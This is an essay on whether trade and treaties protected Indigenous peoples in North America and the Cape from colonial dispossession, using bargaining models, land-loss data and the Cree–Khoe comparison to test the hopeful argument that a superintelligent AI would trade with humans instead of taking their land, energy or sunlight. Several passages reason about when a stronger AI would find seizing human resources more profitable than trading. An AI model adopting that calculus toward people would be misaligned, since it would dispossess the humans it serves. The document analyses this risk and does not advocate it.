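# Whether trade and treaties protected Indigenous peoples from colonial powers, and what follows for humans facing stronger AI

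## The claim that trade protects the weaker party

From the late fifteenth century to the late nineteenth, European empires and the states their settlers founded took control of most of the Americas, Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands. Indigenous peoples fought the newcomers, but they also formed alliances with them and sold them furs, deerskins, food and land. Many negotiated treaties, yet most still lost the greater part of their land and their independence.

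Spain began colonizing the Caribbean after 1492. France, the Netherlands and England founded lasting colonies in North America in the seventeenth century. Britain took over New France in 1763, and the United States spread across the continent in the century after independence. Britain began settling Australia in 1788 and signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in New Zealand in 1840. In 1893, a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy.

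Writers on artificial intelligence have lately taken an interest in this history. They want to know whether a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, would trade with people or take what they have. The hopeful answer rests on an argument that would apply to any two parties of unequal strength:

1. The weaker party can communicate, so the two sides can propose a bargain and understand its terms.
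2. The weaker party has something, or can do something, that the stronger party wants.
3. Trade leaves both sides better off than no trade.
4. The stronger party therefore has a selfish reason to leave the weaker one in place.

Much of this argument's appeal is that it does not depend on anyone being kind. If it is sound, humans would not need to make an AI care about their welfare, as long as they stayed useful to it.

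### Comparative advantage and its hidden assumption

According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Economists credit the principle to David Ricardo, who published it in 1817. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives a worked example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

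| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours for 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours for 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania. In the last row, it bakes 60 buns, makes only 15 hot dogs, and swaps 30 of the buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted and work less, because they give up different amounts to make the same thing. In the time Freedonia needs to make one hot dog, it could bake 2.25 buns, whereas Sylvania could bake only 1.5. Both countries gain at any price between those two figures, and Yudkowsky's example uses two buns per hot dog.

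Comparative advantage does not determine where in that range the price will fall. It therefore leaves open how the two sides divide the gains, as Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out. At two buns per hot dog, Sylvania saves five hours and Freedonia saves one. At just above 1.5 buns, Freedonia would get almost all the benefit, and Sylvania would be barely better off than without trade.

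A deeper problem with the phrase "better off" is that the table compares trade with each country working alone, on its own land, undisturbed. Sherrinford (2024), in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, observes that self-sufficiency is the outside option in Ricardo's model, meaning what a party gets if it refuses a deal. Suppose the ruler of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine. The ruler would still want to divide the work efficiently, so the arithmetic of specialisation would still hold, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend entirely on the ruler's wishes. Horses, the example in Sherrinford's title, never traded with their owners, because they could not opt out.

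*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives another small numerical example of what the assumption leaves out. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make a hamburger and the same to make a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for the hamburger and 20 for the video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain. The person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI spends 10 joules to get a video that it would have needed 20 to make. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person used. Trading saves it 10 joules, and taking the person's energy would bring it a thousand times as much. Taking also uses resources and carries risks, which formal models of the choice between buying and taking include. Still, the example shows that comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade if something else already prevents seizure,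 but that the gains from trade add very little safety on their own.

### Ants, land and sunlight

People who doubt that a powerful AI would bother to trade with humans often say that humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accepts this in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) but disputes the reason. She thinks ants could do work people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, and that for perhaps $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. People could kill the ants and take their dirt, but force would get them almost none of this work.

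Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want done or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a little communication would be enough to start trading. For example, both sides would gain if people could offer a colony a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house at once. An AI could explain itself to humans, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply.

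Grace concedes that ants can do things humans cannot, and that at some stage humans may have no such edge over AI. She replies that this stage need not coincide with AI becoming very powerful, and that people might keep a range of niche uses for a while. She does not dwell on a weakness in her example, which is that ants own almost nothing people want. Because the example involves a weak party with useful skills but no valuable property, it cannot show what happens when the weak party holds property the strong one wants.

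Native Americans were in that position, which is why Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, mentions them. His essay answers people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky calculates that giving up that share would be like Bernard Arnault giving up $77 of a $170 billion fortune, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. Humans could trade for the light only if they could turn it into something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange if they could.

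He then says that Ricardo's law did not guarantee that Europeans would do best by trading peacefully and leaving Native Americans their land. He writes, "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." Sherrinford suggests a better way to put this. Ricardo's model does imply that Europe could grow richer through peaceful trade, but it does not rule out that Europe could grow richer still by taking the land, and a conqueror may sometimes take both the land and the labour. Yudkowsky also gives no historical evidence, so his explanation of what happened in North America is only a suggestion.

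In 2025, a debate about AI led to a dispute over how much colonists had traded with Native Americans. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, had built a tool to illustrate how comparative advantage would divide work between people and AIs, which *On comparative advantage and AGI* also discusses. Krier did not claim that comparative advantage alone would make advanced AI turn out well, but a critic on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, attacked the whole line of thought. The critic wrote in passing that "we" did not trade with ants and "didn't trade much" with Native Americans. A reader called this badly wrong and listed the fur trade, the deerskin trade, the use of wampum (shell beads) as legal currency in Massachusetts, and the purchase of large tracts of land from tribes. The critic replied that trade was still very minor next to the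 amount of theft.

In the same exchange, Matthew Barnett defended a position close to Grace's, using mosquitoes instead of ants. He thinks people would gladly supply mosquitoes with stored animal blood if they would stop biting, and that this would cost less than wiping them out, but nobody can make an agreement with a mosquito. Barnett concluded that the usual barrier to trade is coordination, not a difference in power. He limited this to a general point about trade and declined to extend it to AI without a much longer argument. The mosquito example has the same limitation as the ant example, because mosquitoes could offer to stop being a nuisance but have no land to sell.

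### What the two sides exchanged

The reader was right about the facts. The economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis trace the North American fur trade back to European fishermen off Newfoundland, who bartered knives and cloth for pelts. Specialised firms appeared in the late sixteenth century, when beaver hats became fashionable, and the trade spread along the St Lawrence, the Ottawa and the Mississippi. The Hudson's Bay Company, which the English crown chartered in 1670, took in about 35,000 beaver skins a year during the 1720s at York Factory, one of its posts on Hudson Bay. England exported 21 million beaver and felt hats in the seventy years to 1770.

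Further south the main commodity was deerskin. According to Teach TN History, a teaching resource on Tennessee, colonial exports were 53,000 to 54,000 skins a year between 1698 and 1715 and around 160,000 in 1748. By 1764 the British superintendent for Indian affairs in the south claimed they were nearly 400,000, though that number was his assertion, not a count.

Indigenous suppliers gained from this as well as European buyers. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*, drawing on work by Carlos and Lewis on York Factory, describes an initial rise in the standard of living of First Nations, the term for most of Canada's Indigenous peoples. The two sides could communicate, the weaker one had goods that the stronger one wanted, and both gained for a time from exchanging them. Those are the conditions under which trade is supposed to protect the weaker party, so this history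 is a real test of the claim.

The critic's reply that theft far outweighed trade is hard to assess because land was one of the things exchanged. According to the reference article *Indian Treaties*, Europeans and Americans used treaties to make alliances with Native Americans and, most often, to acquire land from them. A transfer of land, or of authority over it, by treaty or sale is called a cession. Some cessions were fair bargains, some were frauds, and many fell in between, so no one can neatly separate the trade from the theft.

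*American Indian Treaties*, from the US National Archives, counts 377 treaties between the federal government and Indian nations from 1774 to 1871. Other totals differ mainly because of what they include. *Indian Treaties and Congresses* lists at least 367 that the Senate ratified, over 150 more that it never ratified, and probably more than 200 from the colonial period. *Treaties in the United States of America*, from ATNS, counts over 500 from 1778 to 1871, of which the United States ratified about 374. There may have been thousands since 1492, including agreements that towns, companies and individual colonies made.

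### How much land was lost

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) provides the best overall measurement of land loss in the contiguous United States. The researchers compared each tribe's earliest documented lands with its lands today, using treaty records, court cases, federal data and the tribes' own archives. Tribes once had a documented presence across about 7.0 million square kilometres and now have a formally recognised presence in about 427,000, a fall of 93.9 percent.

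Several nations often used the same territory, so Farrell and colleagues also calculated the loss by counting each shared area once for every tribe in it. By that measure, the tribes' total land fell by 98.9 percent. Of the tribes in the data, 42.1 percent have no federally or state-recognised land. The rest hold an average of 2.6 percent of the area they once had, and the median is 0.4 percent.

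These estimates could be too high or too low. Farrell and colleagues mapped historical lands by county, so they counted a whole county even where a tribe used only part of it, but they expect gaps in the records to make the historical total too low. The present-day figure includes statistical areas in Oklahoma as well as reservations, so it does not measure how much land tribes own. These problems are too small to change the result much. A more important problem for testing whether trade protects is that the totals combine land that nations sold willingly, land they ceded under pressure and land they lost in war.

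### Sovereignty, property and survival

Losing land could mean losing property, sovereignty, or both. Property is ownership of land within a system of law. Sovereignty is the right to govern a territory and decide its law. A foreigner who buys a farm in France acquires property, but the farm remains under French law. When an Indigenous nation ceded land to the United States, it usually gave up both property and sovereignty. The National Archives' *Treaty of 1868* distinguishes treaties that extinguished Native title to land from agreements on other matters, including trade and the tribes' status as dependent nations.

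Indian nations lost sovereignty in law as well as in practice. Until about 1832, according to the National Archives, the United States negotiated with them as separate sovereigns, and the resulting treaties were nearly identical in form to the one that ended its own war with Britain. American citizens needed a passport to cross Indian land. From 1832 the government regarded these nations as "domestic, dependent tribes", and in 1871 the House of Representatives stopped recognising them as independent nations with which the country could make treaties. Existing treaties remained legally valid, according to ATNS.

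A people could therefore own land under someone else's government, or go on running its own affairs on a small fraction of its former territory. It could also lose nearly all its land and survive, as many nations did. The answer to whether trade "protected" a nation may differ for its land, its self-government and the lives of its members. The effect on lives is the hardest to judge from the totals, because epidemics killed great numbers of people whatever their dealings with Europeans had been.

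People in the AI debate don't always mean the same loss either. Grace is mainly answering the fear that AI would exterminate people, and she allows that humans might remain useful even if AI systems took all power from them, in which case they would survive without governing themselves. In Yudkowsky's case, losing the resource would also mean dying, because nobody can live on an Earth without sunlight, whereas a people who lose their land can still live on a reservation.

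If a profitable trade delayed dispossession for a century, it protected the people who lived during that century, even if their descendants lost the land. But crediting trade with the delay requires evidence that the colonial power could have taken the land sooner and that the trade gave it a reason to wait.

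## How a stronger party chooses between buying and taking

Governments often bought Indigenous land that they could have taken by force. Economists who have studied this choice in the United States explain it mainly by the cost of war. Their work also shows how an Indigenous nation could lose nearly all its bargaining power while the government kept buying its land.

### Raid or trade

In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) treated each land dispute between settlers and an Indian nation as a choice between fighting and negotiating. In the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of their model, both sides claim the same land, and each can press its claim or drop it. If both press, they can agree on an exchange or fight. Both sides would lose lives and money in a war, so both could do better by settling on a price that reflects the war's probable outcome.

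Shawn Regan of the Property and Environment Research Center writes in *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, published in The American Conservative, that better weapons make fighting easier and therefore more likely. He adds that clear land rights make negotiating easier when neighbouring tribes recognise them.

The first years of American independence fit this account well. The new government first insisted that Indian nations, most of which had sided with Britain, had forfeited their land and were owed nothing for it. The historian Eric Foner, in the London Review of Books (2006), calls this a recipe for continuous and expensive warfare. In the Northwest Territory, the region north of the Ohio River, several nations formed an alliance that could match any force the United States had on the frontier. In the autumn of 1790, the alliance humiliated militia units under General Josiah Harmar,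 according to Central Michigan University's *The Historical Context Preceding Treaty Negotiation in the 1820s*.

The United States had little money and no standing army, and it feared an invasion from Canada. By 1790, according to Carlos, Feir and Redish in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, the government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in a 1792 letter that if a few intruders on Indian land started a war, their settlements would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He thought sending troops against the intruders would be both fairer and cheaper.

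Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties with the number of battles in each decade. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaty-making stopped.

They gave two main reasons for the change. First, the frontier had moved. Eastern tribes were mostly farmers with well-defined land, whereas the Plains nations followed the bison and, they argued, found it harder to enforce a claim to any particular area. Second, the United States had acquired a standing army. Before then, settlers who wanted Indian land had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, which gave them a reason to seek a peaceful solution. A professional army relieved them of most of that burden.

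### What a peaceful price depends on

The threat of war can set the price of land even if nobody fights. Suppose, for example, that a tract is worth V = 100 to settlers and B = 80 to the people who hold it. If they go to war, the settlers win with probability p, the winner gets the whole tract, and each side bears costs of c = 10.

The holders have a 1 − p chance of keeping their land in a war, so fighting is worth (1 − p)B − c to them. They are better off selling at any price above that. For the settlers, fighting is worth pV − c and buying is worth V minus the price, so they prefer to buy when the price is below (1 − p)V + c.

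| Settlers' chance of winning | Least the holders will accept | Most the settlers will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 85 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 75% | 10 | 35 |
| 95% | 0 | 15 |

In the last row, the second formula gives −6. The holders would lose more by fighting than by handing over the land for nothing, so the lowest possible price is zero.

If neither side could use force, the price would have to be between 80 and 100. At even odds of winning a war, the settlers will pay at most 60, which is less than the land is worth to the holders. The holders still prefer a sale to a war, but they would much rather have been left alone. When the settlers are 95 percent sure of winning, the holders may get nothing. Someone who counted only treaties and battles would record every row of the table as a peaceful purchase.

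The threat of war can even produce a sale that would otherwise make no economic sense. Suppose the land is worth only 60 to the settlers and still 80 to its holders. Without the threat, they could not agree on a price. At even odds in a war, the holders will accept as little as 30 and the settlers will pay up to 40, so the land passes to the people who value it less. A signed treaty that includes a payment is therefore weak evidence that both sides gained, except in comparison with war.

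These prices hold only if the settlers would attack when the holders refused to sell. In the original example, settlers with less than a 10 percent chance of winning would expect to lose more than they gained by attacking, so the holders could safely turn down anything below 80. Many early colonists were in roughly that position. The law professor Stuart Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), the book Foner reviewed, that these colonists had to buy partly because they lacked the power to dispossess anyone.

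Once the settlers can expect to win, the cost of war does much more to help the holders get paid for their land than to help them keep it. The land changes hands in every row of the table. At 95 percent odds, war would have to cost the settlers more than 95, nearly the full value of the tract, to deter them from taking it. Doubling the land's value, V, to 200 would raise the most the settlers would pay at those odds by only 5.

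A war would also interrupt trade in other goods. Suppose each side would lose 20 in trade by fighting, but could go on trading after a land sale. At even odds of winning the war, the settlers would now pay up to 80 for the land, and the holders would accept as little as 10. Trade makes war less attractive to both sides, but it doesn't determine which side gets the benefit of avoiding it. Settlers who could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would pay the holders less than they would without the trade.

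### Why bargaining broke down

If a war always leaves the two sides with less to divide, they should always be able to find a price that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail to agree because they disagree about who would win. Suppose the settlers put their chances at 80 percent, while the holders put the settlers' chances at 30 percent. The settlers will then pay no more than 30, and the holders will accept no less than 46. Carlos and colleagues note that beliefs about relative power play a part in Anderson and McChesney's model. Bargains could also fail because neither side could be sure the other would keep its word once the balance of power changed.

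A standing army would not cause more wars just by being stronger. In the example, its strength raises the settlers' chance of winning, which lowers the price but leaves a peaceful sale possible. Anderson and McChesney's argument depends on who paid for the army and who gained from using it. Settlers could lobby Washington to seize land at the taxpayers' expense. A standing army also created a class of professional soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare", in a passage that the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* quotes. If the people who decide on war gain 10 from it instead of losing 10, then at 95 percent odds they would rather fight than buy at any price.

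As an illustration, Regan quotes General William Sherman, who complained in 1866 that he could not see how to find "a decent excuse for an Indian war". The complaint fits the idea that some officers wanted wars, but one general's remark doesn't show that the army started them to keep itself employed.

The timing gives the theory only limited support. *The War-Treaty Ratio* dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, about when battles began to outnumber treaties, while The American Conservative puts the decisive change after the Civil War. Among other changes over the same period, the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and Congress promised railway companies land that Indian nations still held. With only one turning point to explain, it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the army.

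Both counts have problems. Treaties stopped after 1871 because Congress ended them by law. It did so partly because the House of Representatives resented having to fund treaties that only the Senate approved. The government kept acquiring land in other ways, including through negotiated agreements. The number of battles depends heavily on what counts as one. Carlos and colleagues took their count from a 1932 atlas that lists 160 major battles between the Revolution and 1890, but they also cite a study of army records that covers more than 1,800 violent incidents between 1830 and 1897.

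They also give reasons to doubt that Indian land rights were unclear. Indigenous nations knew their boundaries and sometimes went to war when others ignored them. Many treated migratory game such as bison as common property, but the territory itself still had owners. American negotiators may still have found it harder to work out whom to pay on the Plains than in Ohio, so this part of the explanation could be partly right.

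### A single lawful buyer

The legal scholar Eric Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), accepts that the United States took little land by direct force. But he objects to sorting the history into raids and trades, because he thinks the government mixed methods from across a continuum between the two. In his view, colonists and Americans chose whatever combination got them the land most cheaply. He calls this "efficient expropriation", where expropriation means taking property without the owner's free consent or without fair payment.

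Kades argues that battles and massacres were rare because wars of conquest weren't worth the lives, money, time and risk they required of the colonists. He thinks the colonists would have been more brutal if brutality had required less of these. The war against the Seminoles in Florida from 1835 to 1842 gives an idea of the losses. According to Foner, about 1,500 American soldiers and a similar number of Seminoles died in it.

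The colonists could also keep the price of land down by not bidding against each other. In the example, if each side is equally likely to win a war, a lone buyer who makes a final offer can get the land for little more than 30. Two settlers bidding against each other might push the price close to 100, even though the holders are no stronger militarily, because each settler would rather pay 99 than lose land worth 100 to the other. This assumes that the settlers' government would recognise the winner's title.

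British and American law removed this competition through the preemption right, a government's claim to be the only lawful buyer of Indigenous land. The Royal Proclamation of 1763 allowed only the Crown to buy Indian territory, and only at a public meeting. In 1790 Congress declared that no purchase from an Indian nation was valid without a public treaty under federal authority. Some people still bought privately. George Washington told his agents to buy as much western land as they could and to keep the purchases secret because they were illegal. But, as Carlos and colleagues explain, a private buyer could not register the land or borrow against it.

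The Supreme Court upheld the preemption right in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823. Two land companies had bought large tracts from Indian nations in Illinois country in 1773 and 1775, and William McIntosh had later bought land there from the federal government. The court ruled unanimously for McIntosh. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Indian nations had a legal right to occupy and use their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased. Only the United States could end their right of occupancy, by purchase or by a just war. Kades found that disease had decimated the nations that sold the land, and that the two sides in the case had probably staged the dispute.

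Marshall based his ruling on "discovery", the rule by which European powers had divided their claims in the Americas. The rule determined which European government could deal with a given Indian nation, so strictly speaking it did not govern what the nation itself was free to do. Justice Joseph Story, who had joined the opinion, said in a speech five years later that the decision violated natural law and moral right.

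The single-buyer rule had another purpose besides keeping prices low. If a colonist bought a farm from an Indian nation, it was unclear whether colonial law or the nation's law applied there. When the colonial government bought the land instead, the border moved and the land came under colonial law. Chiefs from 24 nations agreed to this arrangement in the Treaty of Niagara in 1764, so they must have seen some advantage in it, perhaps as a defence against private land buyers. But the rule also meant that a nation that wanted to sell could no longer look for a better offer.

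Rivalry between empires had once given Indian nations some of the same advantage. While France and Britain competed for allies, taking land by force might have driven a nation to the other side. France withdrew from most of the continent in 1763. In 1803 it sold the United States its claim to the Louisiana Territory, the western half of the Mississippi basin, for $15 million. Carlos and colleagues argue that the United States acquired only the exclusive right to negotiate with the Indigenous nations there, since they still held the land.

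### Disease, game and violence before the offer

Kades gives disease and the destruction of game a much larger role than war. He calls them the colonists' "natural allies". An epidemic left a nation with fewer fighters and fewer people to use its territory. When settlers killed off the deer near the frontier, hunting grounds lost much of their value to the people who depended on them.

Both changes lower the price the holders will accept. Suppose the loss of game reduces the land's value to them from 80 to 40. At even odds in a war, they will now accept 10 instead of 30. If an epidemic also raises the settlers' chance of winning to 75 percent, they will accept almost nothing, although the land is still worth 100 to the settlers. The holders might then sell willingly, and nobody at the negotiation would need to threaten them. Banner similarly observes that after epidemics, some nations had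 more land than they could use, so it made sense for them to sell part of it.

Kades believes that American law made use of these effects. The government surveyed land in a compact grid and offered it cheaply, which brought many settlers to the frontier, where they spread disease and thinned the game. He also builds on the economist Douglas Allen, who argued that settlers with free or subsidised land served as a cheap border militia. This claim is harder to prove than the one about rival buyers. A government that wanted revenue and votes would also have had reason to sell small farms cheaply, and almost any rule that lowered the cost of getting land would fit Kades's theory. Carlos and colleagues also cite recent scholars who think earlier historians overstated the effect of European diseases.

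There is better evidence that nearby settlement led to land loss, whatever the mechanism. Carlos and colleagues recorded when an Indigenous nation first ceded any land in each of 1,855 present-day counties, from 1790 to 1871. They estimated that even a sparse settler population in a neighbouring county made a cession more likely in the following decade, after allowing for settlers in the county itself. Scarcer game, squatters or the fear of violence could explain this.

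Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, turned Kades's argument into a formal model. They wanted to drop the assumption, which they attribute to Anderson and McChesney, that the two sides either traded freely or fought an all-out war. Their game has four stages:

1. The settlers arrive and choose a level of violence, which includes threats and settlement that cuts off food or spreads disease.
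2. The Indigenous people decide how strongly to resist.
3. The settlers offer compensation for the land.
4. The Indigenous people accept the offer or reject it, and rejection leads to war.

The settlers in this game use violence before making an offer because it lowers the price they have to pay for the land. They use more violence when resistance is harder for the other side, and less when violence has worse consequences for themselves. When outside activists make resistance easier, the settlers use less violence and pay more. A deal that avoids war can therefore still be the product of violence, and when it is, the signature is weak evidence of consent.

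The model also includes economic dependence, measured by how much the Indigenous people value what the settlers offer. A people who can feed and equip themselves may have little use for the settlers' money or goods, so the settlers would have to offer a great deal. In the earlier example, holders who valued a payment in full would accept 30 at even odds. Holders who valued it at half would need 60, the most the settlers would pay. At 40 percent they would need 75, so the two sides would fight.

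Greater dependence thus makes purchase more likely and seizure less likely by lowering the price of the land. Trade could create that dependence. People who relied on imported guns, cloth and metal tools had more use for what the settlers offered, and debts to traders could add to the pressure to sell. On this account, trade gave settlers a reason to avoid war, as the hopeful view of trade predicts, but no reason to stop acquiring land.

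Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo suggest their model may help explain the wars in the West. Peoples with especially strong ties to their land would have wanted a higher price than settlers were willing to pay, and settlers may have had less success in making them dependent. Unclear land rights are a competing explanation. The paper's historical examples illustrate its argument but do not test it against the other explanation.

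### What the United States paid

Felix Cohen, who founded the academic study of American Indian law, wrote in 1947 that the United States had paid for almost every square foot of the country. He took this as a sign that the government had sincerely tried to deal fairly. Whether the payments support that conclusion depends on how large they were.

The Independent Institute reports Anderson and McChesney's total as about $800 million by the twentieth century. That is about 50 cents an acre for the roughly 6.6 million square kilometres that tribes lost in the contiguous United States. This average is very rough because the total adds up dollars from different periods.

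Some land went for much less. Under the Morrill Act of 1862, Congress gave states federal land to fund universities. Reporters for the Pulitzer Center (2020) traced about 10.7 million acres of it to nearly 250 tribes, bands and communities. The United States had paid them less than $400,000 in all, or under 4 cents an acre, and in many cases had paid nothing. In 1820 Congress had set the minimum price for public land at $1.25 an acre, more than thirty times as much.

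A railway company nearly got a similar bargain in 1868. A proposed treaty would have sold 8 million acres of Osage land directly to the company at 20 cents an acre (Carlos, Feir and Redish 2021, working version). Settlers objected because they wanted the land themselves, and their allies in the House of Representatives stopped the treaty.

The gap between these prices and the official minimum is only a rough measure of coercion. The government had to survey the land before selling it, and land far from any road or railway was worth less than it would be twenty years later. Some public land attracted no buyers at $1.25 an acre, and from 1854 the government offered land that had been on the market for thirty years at 12.5 cents an acre. Payments to Indian nations could also include goods, services, hunting rights and a reservation, which a cash price per acre leaves out.

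In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) addressed coercion more directly, developing a theory of how force affects a negotiated settlement and testing it on treaties between the United States and Indian tribes. Wood concluded that the government had used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid, as the bargaining example would predict.

Carlos and colleagues point out, however, that Indian land became more valuable as settlers moved closer, which may have raised the price that nations could get for it. The bargaining example suggests that a nation with a good chance of holding off an army would have received much of that increase, and a nation with little chance would have received hardly any. Carlos and colleagues did not collect the prices of ceded land that could test this, and they call for more research on treaty terms.

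### Purchase or conquest

Banner argues that most land changed hands through purchases and treaties, which were neither wholly voluntary nor wholly coerced. He thinks earlier historians paid too much attention to land that settlers seized. In the early colonies, Indians sold land to strengthen alliances or to get manufactured goods that only the settlers could supply. They learned the property market well enough that a land dealer complained in the 1760s that it was hard to buy from them "without paying too much".

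In Banner's account, sales became more coercive over time, and independence was a turning point. London had often tried to restrain settlers to avoid wars. The new American governments answered to voters who wanted Indian land, and the federal government expected to earn much of its income by reselling it.

In his review in the London Review of Books, Foner accepts much of this but objects to the overall picture. Banner writes that settlers obtained far more land by purchase than by conquest, and Foner replies that Banner gives no figures to support this. Foner also writes that Americans clearly cared about going through the forms of a sale, but that in important cases "it was conquest all the same". In 1794 General Anthony Wayne defeated an Indian force at the Battle of Fallen Timbers, and a treaty then transferred most of Ohio and Indiana to the United States for a fee. Twenty years later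 Andrew Jackson beat the Creeks and made them sign away much of Georgia and Alabama.

The figures from Carlos and colleagues give Banner's argument some of the support that Foner found missing. In about two-thirds of the counties they studied, an Indigenous nation had ceded some land by the 1830s. Much of the transfer therefore began while treaties still far outnumbered battles. But the count includes land ceded after Fallen Timbers and the Creek War, and it does not distinguish those cessions from sales by nations that could have refused.

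Banner's idea of degrees of consent helps make that separation because it focuses on what would have happened if a nation had refused. An early colonial seller who refused might have kept the land and gone on trading with the settlers or their rivals. The Creeks in 1814 faced an army that had already defeated them in war. Foner is right that calling both transactions purchases hides the most important difference between them.

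## Trade in furs and food against demand for farmland

An Indigenous nation could most safely refuse to sell land when the newcomers had little use for it. A fur company needed hunters who knew the country, trapped there through the winter and brought their pelts to a trading post, so it lost its supply if they left. A farmer wanted the fields and pastures, and the people already using them were in the way. Two groups of newcomers could therefore trade the same amount with a nation while one wanted it to stay and the other wanted it to leave.

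### Trade income against the value of land

Suppose trade with an Indigenous nation earns the newcomers 3 a year. At 5 percent interest, 60 in the bank would earn as much, so the trade is worth 60 to them if it can go on indefinitely. As in the earlier examples, a war would cost them 10, and would also end the trade. They would have a 95 percent chance of winning.

If the land is worth 40 to them, seizing it brings an average gain of 28 (95 percent of 40, minus 10 for the cost of the war), and they do better to keep trading. If the land is worth 100, seizing it brings an average gain of 85, and they do better to take it, even though the trade is as large as before.

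| Trade income per year | Value of all future trade | Value of the land | Average gain from seizing it | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 28 | Trade |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 85 | Seize |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 28 | Seize |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −0.5 | Leave the land alone |

Trade worth 3 a year changes the outcome only for land worth between about 11 and 74. The newcomers would not fight for land worth less than that even without trade, and they would fight for land worth more despite the trade. To protect land worth 100, the trade would have to earn more than 4.25 a year. Trade also protects the holders less if the newcomers are more impatient, since at 10 percent interest, trade worth 3 a year has a present value of only 30.

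The newcomers might buy the land instead of fighting for it, but the holders would still lose it. The example also treats the newcomers as a single party, when in practice merchants profited from furs and settlers got the farms. The people who wanted the land therefore often did not depend on the trade.

### The Cree and the Khoe

In 1652 the Dutch East India Company set up a station at the Cape of Good Hope to supply its ships with food. It hoped to buy cattle from the Khoe, herders who had lived in the region for about two thousand years. The Hudson's Bay Company began trading with the Cree of subarctic Canada after 1670. *Early modern globalization and the extent of indigenous agency* (Carlos, Green and colleagues, 2025) compares the two relationships because they turned out differently. Within a few decades the Cree had a higher standard of living, while the Khoe had lost cattle and land.

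Better bargaining by the Cree does not explain the difference. *Rethinking Early Globalization*, an African Economic History Network essay based on the same research, reports that both peoples controlled the supply of what the Europeans wanted and had a large say in its price.

The Hudson's Bay Company kept its accounts in "made beaver", a unit equal to one prime pelt. At York Factory, a blanket officially cost 7 made beaver and a gallon of brandy cost 4. The company encouraged its managers to charge more, but Cree traders could take their furs to the French. Carlos and Lewis calculated an index of the European goods hunters received for their furs. At Fort Albany, the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731, then jumped to 81 in 1732, when fur prices rose in Europe and an important French trader entered the region.

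In the 150 years before the Dutch station opened at the Cape, Europeans on about 2,000 passing ships tried to buy meat there, but they often left with too few animals. Green (2025), in *European colonialism and the grand strategy myth*, explains this better than the Dutch officials who blamed a "primitive" grasp of economics. The Khoe kept cattle mainly as a store of wealth, which drought or a raid could wipe out, so they were careful about selling them. They also often didn't want the goods on offer.

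The Hudson's Bay Company could not get beaver without hunters, and it could not force people spread across the northern forest to trap for it. If its suppliers refused to sell, the Dutch company could produce its own meat and grain, provided it had land. It had said it would not expand beyond the station, because of the expense. But the garrison had to eat, more ships kept arriving, and the Khoe remained reluctant to sell.

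In 1657 the company released nine servants to farm for themselves and sell their surplus to the company, as Fourie recounts in *Who was Autshumao's Niece?*. The farmers struggled, and a year later they stole cattle from the Gorinhaikonas, a Khoe group, and war broke out. By the early nineteenth century, the colony was roughly the size of Italy.

Bargaining hard was therefore more dangerous for the Khoe than for the Cree. Each time the Khoe refused an offer, the trade became less valuable to the Dutch and pasture became more valuable. Cattle were also easier to steal than furs, because a settler could drive off a whole herd, while someone had to find and trap each beaver.

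The Hudson's Bay Company's traders stayed in their coastal forts until 1775, according to BCcampus' *Commerce, Collusion and Conflict in the 18th Century*. They ate food from Britain and fish and fowl that Indigenous hunters brought them, and needed no farmland. Thistle's *Indian-European Trade Relations* dates the end of exclusive fur trade contact on the lower Saskatchewan River to 1840, when a missionary arrived, almost two centuries after Europeans and Cree first met there.

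This comparison is good evidence that the newcomers' aims mattered, but weaker evidence that trade protected the Cree. European farmers had little use for subarctic forest, so much of Cree country may have been like the land in the last row of the table, which nobody would have fought for anyway.

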